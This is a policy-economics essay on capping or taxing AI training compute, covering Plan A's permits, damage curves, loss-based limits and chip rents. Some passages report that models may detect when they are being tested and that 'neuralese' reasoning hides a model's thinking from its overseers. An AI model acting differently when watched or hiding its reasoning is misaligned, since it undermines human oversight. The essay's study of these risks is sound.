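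For the same reason, their scheme has no fixed total. If every company doubled its operations, the number of allowances would double. The scheme also has no price floor or ceiling, but a ceiling would matter little because the supply of allowances already grows with demand. The scheme would do almost nothing to limit dangerous training, and might even help it by leaving more chips and electricity available.

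### Plan A and the price of its permits

The largest of the three schemes is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. AI companies publish all their research, and the two countries arrange their data centers so that each can destroy the other's if the deal collapses.

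*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the main rules of a scheme in which permits control how fast the physical side of the AI economy grows. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap their total production of robots and chips. Companies would bid for permits to build robots or chips and could trade the permits freely. The state would pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The rules as quoted set no minimum or maximum permit price.

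These caps are loose for a proposal to limit training. In the scenario, production of robots and chips may still quadruple every year. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say countries would use compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, plus chips equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100s. Running all year, that many H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^32 operations, more than 100,000 times the roughly 10^27 that Bornstein and Bedi give for training a state-of-the-art model. To stop companies from using those chips to train something dangerous, Plan A relies on other rules, including a near-total pause in the mid-2030s once AI matches top human experts.

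The limit on chips could also extend beyond AI companies. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips were on track to roughly double, Plan A might require permits for those too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to avoid than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy the permit before building anything. Their model is about inequality and assumes that humanity has avoided an AI takeover. It also leaves out uncertainty about what the permits will be worth, and that uncertainty is why prices and quantities differ.

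That uncertainty is very large. The scenario puts the price of a permit for one robot at around $200,000 in 2032, which could easily be too low. A robot that did the work of one person paid $50,000 a year would repay the permit in four years, and one that worked three shifts a day would repay it in 16 months. In an economy growing as fast as the scenario assumes, companies might bid far more. But competition among millions of new robots would push down what each could earn.

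The dividend depends on this price. If the government sold all 80 million robot permits in one year at $200,000, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. But the dividend grows to $1 million a year by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, according to the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed two people who helped write the plan. Paying $1 million to each of roughly 340 million Americans would take $340 trillion a year, nearly three times the world's current annual output. The government would have to sell 1.7 billion robot permits a year at $200,000 each, unless chip permits brought in much of the money.

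Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who once worked for the British government, objects to what he calls "state-administered scarcity rents". He doubts that the economy could grow by 50% in 2032, especially if the $1 million dividend is supposed to come from permit revenue. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he doesn't engage with the detailed reasons the plan's proponents have published for expecting explosive growth. It also denies that the plan would nationalise AI companies.

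If growth is as fast as they expect, the dividend is at least arithmetically possible. Starting from 80 million robots, three years of quadrupling production each year would give about 5 billion in 2035, while doubling it each year would give 640 million. The choice of growth limit alone could therefore decide whether the permits could pay for the dividend at a constant price.

A price collar is meant for disagreements this wide. A floor would stop companies from expanding up to the cap if extra robots and chips turned out to be worth little. A ceiling would keep a very high permit price from turning companies against the agreement. But the United States could not sell extra permits on its own whenever its price reached the ceiling, because China would see the additional chips as a violation. The two countries would have to agree in advance on a ceiling and on how many extra permits each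 could sell, which suggests a reserve-backed ceiling.

The dividend would also give governments a financial reason to favour more compute. In the flat-damage example, when compute is worth more than expected, a regulator that auctions all its allowances raises $7.2 billion under the fixed cap, but $7.9 billion if it sells 76 allowances at the $104 million ceiling. When compute is worth less than expected, the floor reduces its revenue from $4.8 billion to $4.2 billion. A government that had promised voters a share of the revenue would be tempted to use the ceiling often and drop the floor.

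## How steeply danger rises with compute

The harm that extra allowances would do depends on the damage curve, which relates the expected harm from AI to the training compute developers use. Supporters of a fixed cap tend to expect a sudden jump in the curve, while a tax works best if harm grows evenly with compute. Nobody has measured the curve, because no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale these policies aim to prevent. Researchers have good evidence about how compute affects what models can do, but weaker evidence about how those abilities lead to harm.

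### Four possible shapes

Expected harm could be proportional to compute, or it could steepen steadily, with each unit adding more than the last. It could also jump at a damage threshold, whose position the regulator might or might not know. The table gives the expected harm in each case, in billions of dollars. As before, developers would use 100 units without a rule, which would cause $10 billion of expected harm in every column.

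| Units of compute used | Proportional | Steadily steepening | Jump at 70 units | Jump at an unknown point between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 | 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 80 | 8 | 6.4 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each unit has a 1% chance of setting off the $10 billion disaster, so it adds $100 million of expected harm, the same as when harm is proportional to compute. If the regulator can narrow the threshold down to between 60 and 80 units, each unit in that range adds $500 million and the others add nothing.

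The two cases would differ after a period of safe use. Suppose developers use 60 units for a year and nothing terrible happens. A regulator that believes in a threshold learns that it must be above 60, so the whole risk now falls on the remaining 40 units, and each adds $250 million in expected harm. If harm is proportional to compute, the 61st unit would still add $100 million. The regulator can rule out a threshold below 60 only if crossing it causes a disaster promptly and training methods stay the same, and neither is likely for AI.

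### From compute to capability

More compute improves models smoothly if researchers measure how well they predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. Its pretraining loss is its average prediction error on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, gives the losses of four of the company's models on a set of unseen maths problems. The loss fell with each increase in compute, without a sudden drop. It was 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 for models that used roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, respectively.

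Broad measures of ability have also risen in small steps. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, and no new record beat the previous one by more than three points. But developers changed much besides compute during that year, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute. An average of many tests can also hide a jump in one of them.

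Some abilities appear suddenly, even when error rates fall smoothly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Many of the things people fear from AI, such as a long cyberattack, are tasks of this kind.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed something similar in coding. He wrote in January 2026 that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were only incrementally better than earlier ones but had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now handle many much harder problems.

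Mathematics is a larger example. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures loss as log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over a test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to only 47% for the model that made discoveries. Later stages of training probably also helped.

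Past losses did not show where this would happen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

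### From capability to harm

The link between capability and harm is much less certain, because harm also depends on who uses a model, what defences other people have, and whether anyone can stop the model from misbehaving. No one has data on harm comparable to the data on model loss.

Pachocki gives one reason to expect the curve to steepen. He thinks as loss falls further, today's methods of checking whether a model's goals are safe will work less well, and models will more often detect that they are being tested. Extra compute would then add danger both by making models more capable and by weakening the checks on them.

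Two equally capable models can also differ in how dangerous they are. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares a very large model that reasons in readable text with a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson thinks the large model is probably safer, because its developers can follow what it is doing. If so, a compute limit could increase the danger by pushing developers towards smaller models whose reasoning they can't follow.

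Of the four shapes, a jump at a known number of operations is the hardest to defend. The smooth fall in loss doesn't show where the jump would be, and when abilities did appear suddenly, they surprised even the people training the models. A steadily steepening curve and a jump at an unknown point both fit the evidence, which is too thin to choose between them. These two shapes can also look much alike. If many dangers each have their own threshold, the total danger rises in small steps, and the rise steepens if more of the thresholds lie at high levels of compute.

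### Why the curve moves

Even a regulator that knew this year's exact curve relating danger to compute would soon need a new one, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this gain, all roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

Most of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, so the split could differ at the frontier. If the split is similar there, MIRI's plan to restrict research on algorithms would also have to cover data preparation.

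Magic's results show how much the capability achievable under a fixed compute limit can rise. Its model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic says its run used about half as much compute as GPT-3's did in 2020. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations, so DeepSeek's run would have taken about 7 × 10^24. MIRI's ban on new models above 10^24 operations would have stopped DeepSeek's run but not Magic's, though inspectors would have had to approve Magic's run and its methods.

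If a new method makes each operation do the work of two, a damage threshold at 70 units moves to 35. At the new position, marginal damage per unit is twice as high and its slope, b, is four times as large. But if developers also get twice as much value from each operation, the slope of their marginal cost, c, and the variance, σ², quadruple too. Weitzman's Δ, which is σ²(c − b)/2c², then stays the same. Such a method makes the level of a cap or a tax out of date but doesn't change which of the two is better.

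Reinforcement learning has also moved the curve. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. That 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the Epoch index's pace between March 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

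In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

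For a limit written in FLOP, why OpenAI's loss fell matters more than how fast it fell. A per-run limit would have prevented much of the fall if it came from bigger runs, but if it came from better methods, the same limit would have allowed a much more capable model than the regulator had in mind. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and therefore prefers perplexity to compute as a measure.

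The online commentator gw offers a less dramatic explanation for the fast fall in loss in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once while also using more compute. If so, the loss fell fast because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should slow again. gw calls this the explanation to beat but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

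*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes only what its title says, and the data can hardly support more. They come from one company, and Mowshowitz notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. Even if pretraining was only catching up, a regulator that set a FLOP limit late in 2025, after nearly three years in which pretraining had barely improved, would have had no warning of what the same compute could do by the following summer.

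### The largest run, the year's total or the stock of chips

The damage curve also depends on which compute the regulator counts. The largest training run matters most if the danger comes from one extremely capable model. Total compute for the year matters more if the danger comes from how fast the field advances or how many groups can build a dangerous model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues for limiting research as a whole. If a rule restricts only the finished models, developers can keep discovering better methods in small experiments, and those methods can all be applied when the limit loosens or a rival steals them. That would make total compute, including experiments, a better guide to danger than the compute used in the largest training run.

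A third possibility is that danger depends on how many chips already exist. Davidson's article for Forethought raises this as an objection to Plan A, which would slow the development of algorithms from about 2030 but let the number of chips grow. Chips can serve customers or run safety research for years and then, if the deal collapses, switch within hours to powering an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems.

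The plan estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one. Each might fear that another would go first, which would make the deal less stable.

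Damage from carbon dioxide can be treated as nearly flat because one year's emissions add little to the stock. That reasoning doesn't apply to these chips, because Plan A's stock grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033. At the end of each year, four-fifths of the chips would be less than a year old, so one year of loose limits could transform the stock. A cap on training compute wouldn't prevent this, because developers could keep buying chips for other uses.

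Plan A's answer is the arrangement that lets each country destroy the other's data centers. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government. Davidson doubts that this would work. The explosion might be over before anyone detected it, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centers. Above all, the other country might not destroy them, because its own data centers would be destroyed in return, along with the chip factories and robots that would by then make up most of the physical economy, and it would still be behind.

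Other replies question the argument itself. Research needs more than compute, and some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so it is implausible that a year of progress could happen in a day. The speed of an intelligence explosion may also matter less than how well people understand AI when it starts, and a slowdown gives them longer to learn. Letting the number of chips grow also has an advantage over letting algorithms improve, because a secret project can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can hide a huge data center.

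These replies weaken the claim about speed more than the worry about collapse. Plan A's own proponents put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50%. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without any deal and 2% if the deal holds. With even odds of collapse, the deal raises the overall risk if the risk after a collapse is above 18%. If the risk without a deal is 99%, as some pessimists believe, the deal is worth trying no matter how many chips it leaves behind. Davidson makes the same point about pessimists and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

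He leans towards doing the opposite, at least at first, by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if better algorithms were producing models nobody could trust, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

Because the damage curve moves whenever methods improve, some people would rather limit what models can do than the compute used to train them. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross the first until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set another limit further on.

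In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and said that agreeing on common limits would be wise and would help keep AI safe and under control. He also said that discussing perplexity could advance the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

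A limit on loss would solve the problem that Magic's model poses for a FLOP limit. If two models predict text equally well, they are equally close to the limit, even if one used 50 times as much compute. Making pretraining more efficient would only let developers reach the limit for less money.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of models' capability. As Lorica summarises the reply, a limit on loss would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.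 GPT-4o and o3 support Kaplan's objection, since a limit on loss would have treated them the same.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total error of 12. If one company splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and Magic already does so by measuring loss per byte of text. But companies also test on different private data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Kaplan, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

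An outside auditor could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text, but developers might still cheat. Stein-Perlman thinks they could easily make a model worse at predicting text while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that such sabotage would be fairly easy, but he considers most other measures of capability even easier to game. Stein-Perlman prefers to slow AI by capping compute.

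Loss also can't replace compute in a trading scheme, because it doesn't add up across models. Ten runs of 10^26 operations use 10^27 in total, but adding the losses of ten models that each score 0.8 gives a meaningless number. A government could ban models below a certain loss or charge a fee for each one, but it couldn't divide a national budget of loss into allowances. It could still measure loss, along with abilities that come from reinforcement learning, to judge when to tighten a cap on compute or raise a tax on it.

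## How uncertain the cost of restraint is, and how fast the rule can be revised

The regulator's uncertainty about cost, σ², affects how much the choice between a tax and a cap matters. Rental prices for AI chips are the best public evidence of how hard it is to forecast the value of training.

### What chip rents show

Wayne Nelms, who helped found Ornn, a start-up that collects compute prices, in 2025, told Semafor that everyone asked at the time why the cost of compute would ever go up. By May 2026, the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had doubled since February. The older H100 had become 63% more expensive in a month, by Ornn's figures, partly because memory was scarce.

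Even the current rental price of an H100 is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so a run of 10^27 operations takes about 278 million chip-hours. That would cost roughly $760 million at the index price and $980 million at the median advertised price.

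In the worked example, a unit of compute is worth $20 million more or less than the expected $100 million. If the deviation were $63 million instead, σ² would rise from 400 to almost 4,000, and according to the formula, the choice of instrument would matter about ten times as much. But the example's straight lines would stop applying before the deviation got that large. With a $63 million deviation and a tax of $100 million, developers would use all 100 units when compute was worth more than expected and none when it was worth less.

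Rents overstate σ², though. The price indexes rely on short-term deals at smaller cloud companies, which Semafor describes as more volatile, and leave out private contracts at firms such as Google and Meta. A monthly jump in rents may hardly affect a developer with a five-year contract.

### Why rent is not the cost of restraint

A developer that forgoes a unit of training also saves the rent on the chips, so a higher rent can make restraint cheaper.

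Suppose the last unit of training allowed under a cap is worth $250 million to a developer and the chips for it rent for $150 million, so an allowance is worth $100 million. If a memory shortage pushes the rent up to $180 million, the allowance falls to $70 million. If a new method instead makes the training worth $280 million, the allowance rises to $130 million, but the rent may barely move, because the cap stops developers from renting more chips for training. A regulator that judged the cost of its cap by rents would think the cost had risen in the first case, when it had fallen, and could miss the increase in the second.

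The regulator can learn even less from rents about c, the slope of the cost curve, because one price gives only one point on the curve. It would also have to know how much developers cut back when training becomes more expensive. If a shortage added $30 million to the cost of each unit and developers dropped 30 units, c would be 1. If they dropped only three, c would be 10. A shortage like the one in 2026 is a good natural experiment for this, but rents alone aren't enough to work out how much training was given up.

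Developers' spending on a training run sets only a lower limit on what the run is worth to them. A company that pays $980 million for a run presumably expects to get at least that much back, and it has no reason to tell a regulator how much more. Its current revenue may also be a poor guide to the run's value. The head of a large data-center operator told Semafor that AI companies are "massively, massively underpricing" their tokens.

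Some of the uncertainty doesn't count toward σ², because σ² covers only what developers know before they act. If nobody can tell what a run will be worth until it has finished, developers can't respond to that information, so that part of the uncertainty favours neither a tax nor a cap.

Both kinds of uncertainty appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence but removed most of what METR had found most informative before publication, saying the details could help competitors. A regulator relying on published material would therefore lack the facts that Weitzman's model assumes firms know. But much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

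### What a futures market could add

Financial exchanges are trying to create a public forecast of chip rental prices. In August 2026, CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* announced futures on rental indexes for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip running for a month, and traders could buy them for any month up to three years ahead. Covering a training run of 10^27 operations on H100s would take about 380,000 contracts.

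CME planned to start trading on October 5, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). A wider consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's chief executive complained about the delay because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

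If these markets attract enough traders, the price of a December 2028 contract would show roughly what traders expect chips to rent for then, and its daily swings would show how unsure they are. That rent forecast would be useful, but a regulator would learn much more about the cost of restraint from futures on the allowances themselves, which exchanges could list only after a government had created the allowances.

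### When value and danger rise together

The collar's price ceiling is based on the assumption that an expensive allowance means restraint has become too costly, but a high price could also mean that compute has become more dangerous.

In 2018 Weitzman defended the usual assumption that surprises about cost and damage are unrelated. He argued that what makes emissions expensive to cut has little to do with what makes them harmful, and he thought the assumption especially reasonable for climate change. Pizer and Prest wrote in 2016 that a correlation between the two could in theory outweigh the slopes, but that nobody had shown it to matter in practice.

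Compute looks different, because a model's capability affects both its value and its danger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Better training methods from such research could raise the value and the danger of each allowance at once. This is an inference from how training works, and no study appears to have measured the correlation for compute.

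The cost of ignoring it can be large. The earlier collar with flat damage (b = 0.25) has a cap of 60 units and a price ceiling of $104 million a unit. When compute is worth $20 million a unit more than expected, the regulator sells 16 extra allowances, which are worth $1,792 million to developers. The table shows how much harm these allowances do if marginal damage has also changed.

| Change in marginal damage per unit | Harm from the 16 extra units | Net effect of selling them | Ideal total use |
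|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million lower | $1,472 million | +$320 million | 84 units |
| None | $1,632 million | +$160 million | 76 units |
| $10 million higher | $1,792 million | 0 | 68 units |
| $20 million higher | $1,952 million | −$160 million | 60 units |
| $30 million higher | $2,112 million | −$320 million | 52 units |

If danger rises by half as much as value, the sale brings no benefit. In the last row, the regulator should tighten the cap to 52 units, but the ceiling requires it to let developers use 76.

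Other surprises don't follow this pattern. A chip shortage raises rents without making training more dangerous. It also makes allowances less valuable, so their price would move toward the floor, and developers would train less. A boom in sales of ordinary products, such as customer-service assistants, could raise the value of the next model without adding much danger, and a ceiling would then work as intended. More reliable models would be both easier to sell and safer, which fits the table's first row.

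More efficient training could even lower the allowance price. If a developer needs ten units of compute to build the one product its customers want, and a new method halves that, it may buy only five. Each unit would then be more dangerous but less in demand. A tax or a price floor would do better than a fixed cap in this case, because developers would use fewer units than the cap allows. Whether better methods raise or lower demand depends on how much more developers would earn from a more capable model. Frontier developers seem to want all the capability they can get, so a breakthrough is more likely to raise demand.

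I would put the greatest weight on breakthroughs, since they could shift value and danger by more than a good year of sales.

A sales boom and a dangerous breakthrough could both push the allowance price to $120 million, so a regulator couldn't tell from the price alone which had happened. Before selling more allowances, the regulator would need to look at what the newest models can do.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

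METR measures capability partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

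Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months. The table shows what would happen to a regulator that expected the old pace to continue but faced the new one instead.

| Time between revisions | Expected growth in time horizon | Actual growth | Actual result as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3.1 |
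| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times | 9.4 |
| 5 years | 380 times | 104,000 times | 270 |

The last row shows how a moderate mistake about the rate of progress compounds when a rule stays fixed. It is not a forecast, because a trend may not last five years.

Specialists make such mistakes too. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best model at the time managed about five. Less than two months later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative, because the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours. That measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's original forecast, but that figure comes from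 different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the January forecast or the March reassessment was more accurate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

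A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

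There is also a dispute about whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, the value of training may be rising much more slowly than the benchmark. But a regulator would then be unsure of both the current level and the trend, which would not justify leaving a rule unchanged for five years.

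### Why waiting makes the choice matter more

Only the unpredictable part of progress adds to σ², through the regulator's forecast error, which grows between revisions. If a regulator knew that the value of compute would double every year, it could write the doubling into the rule.

Suppose the cost of restraint shifts unexpectedly by $20 million a unit each year, up or down, and each shift is permanent and unrelated to earlier ones. The variance is 400 in the first year, 800 in the second and 2,000 in the fifth. If the regulator revises its rule every year, a tax is better than a cap by $150 million a year when damage is flat and worse by $600 million a year when it is steep. If it revises every five years, the tax's average annual advantage rises to $450 million and its average annual disadvantage to $1.8 billion. The swings are so large by the fifth year that the formula is only a rough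 guide, but frequent revision clearly lowers the cost of picking the wrong instrument.

Governments may find it hard to revise a rule that often. The US Clean Air Act requires regulators to review its main air-quality standards every five years, which is slow for AI but not especially slow for a law. The CFTC's extended review of two futures contracts on compute rents was due to end 90 days after CME announced them, which is most of a doubling period at METR's latest rate. A compute regulator would have to make a more contentious decision than whether to allow trading in those contracts.

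Writing an adjustment into the original law could save time. For example, the law could reduce the cap each quarter in line with measured gains in training efficiency. This would account for predictable progress, but the regulator would still need the power to act on surprises.

### How tomorrow's rule can affect today's compute

If developers can save and borrow allowances, a revision can start working before it takes effect. Pizer and Prest show this in a two-period model. The regulator sets the first period's rule without knowing the true costs and damage, learns them, and then sets the second period's rule. Firms know both from the start and can predict what the regulator will do.

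For compute, each period could be a year. With flat damage, the regulator issues 60 allowances in the first year. Suppose compute then turns out to be worth $20 million a unit more than expected in both years, which makes the ideal amount 76 units a year. The regulator issues 92 allowances in the second year, which is 76 plus 16 to make up for the first year's shortfall. Developers anticipate this and borrow 16 allowances in the first year, so they use 76 units each year. If compute is instead worth $20 million a unit less than expected, the regulator issues 28 allowances in the second year. Developers anticipate this too and save 16 allowances from the first year, so they use the ideal 44 units each year.

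The same thing happens with news about danger. If marginal damage is $30 million a unit higher than the regulator believed, developers should use only 36 units a year. They expect 12 new allowances in the second year, so they save 24 of their original 60, and compute use falls a year before the cap does. Under a tax of $100 million a unit, developers would keep using 60 units until the regulator raised the tax to $124 million.

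In 2004 the US government began to discuss stricter limits for its sulphur dioxide allowance market, none of which would have applied before 2010. Power companies could save allowances for later, so the price rose almost immediately. From 2006 it fell as officials reconsidered and a court challenge succeeded, and it reached zero before any new policy took effect. Pizer and Prest point out that a tax would have missed the early improvement but would have kept the old level of protection until someone changed the tax.

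The price of allowances also depends on what developers expect politically. If they expected the next government to scrap a compute cap, they would have no reason to save allowances that would soon be worthless. They would use them immediately, and the price would collapse while the cap was still in force. This is a realistic worry, since Biden's executive order on AI was revoked by his successor. Pizer and Prest call influences like this "noise", and in their model it is what can make a price preferable again.

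One estimate for climate change is that tradable quantities are worth $2 billion more than a price over five years, if governments update the policy every five years for good reasons. The advantage is larger when updates are less frequent. At METR's latest rate, there would be almost 17 doublings in five years, so the surprises between updates could be far larger for compute, and a market that reacted to them early could be worth more.

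The conditions are also harder to meet. The proof requires a final period in which the uncertainty is resolved, but people may disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe until one happens. Developers may also misjudge the regulator. A developer that thinks its models are safe may expect looser rules when the regulator is about to tighten them, and it would then use more compute just when the regulator wants it to use less.

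### Saving allowances for one enormous run

Weitzman found in 2018 that letting firms save and borrow allowances is never the best choice when the regulator can't revise the rule. In his model, the regulator sets allowances for two periods at once, while firms know the costs of both periods from the beginning. Either a fixed price or a fixed quantity in each period does better, whatever the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves.

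The worked example shows why. Let the $20 million surprises in two successive years be unrelated, with 120 allowances for the two years together. If compute is more valuable than expected in one year and less valuable in the other, developers use 80 units in the first case and 40 in the second, as they would under a tax. If both years bring the same surprise, they have nothing to gain by moving allowances and use 60 each time, as they would under a cap. Saving and borrowing is therefore halfway between the two:

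| Average gain per year over a fixed annual cap | Saving and borrowing | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Flat damage (b = 0.25) | +$75 million | +$150 million |
| Steep damage (b = 4) | −$300 million | −$600 million |

In Weitzman's model, a tax lets the quantity of compute vary more than a cap with saving and borrowing does. The regulator should therefore use a tax if that variation is desirable, and otherwise a cap that forbids saving and borrowing. This doesn't contradict Pizer and Prest, whose regulator issues new allowances after learning more. They value saving because it lets developers react early to the next rule, and Weitzman's model has no next rule within the cycle.

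Williams made a simpler recommendation, that regulators let firms save allowances for later use if the pollutant builds up over time (a stock pollutant), but not if it does its damage as it is released (a flow pollutant). A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a factory emits it this year or next, but a ton of smoke does more harm on a day when the air is already smoky.

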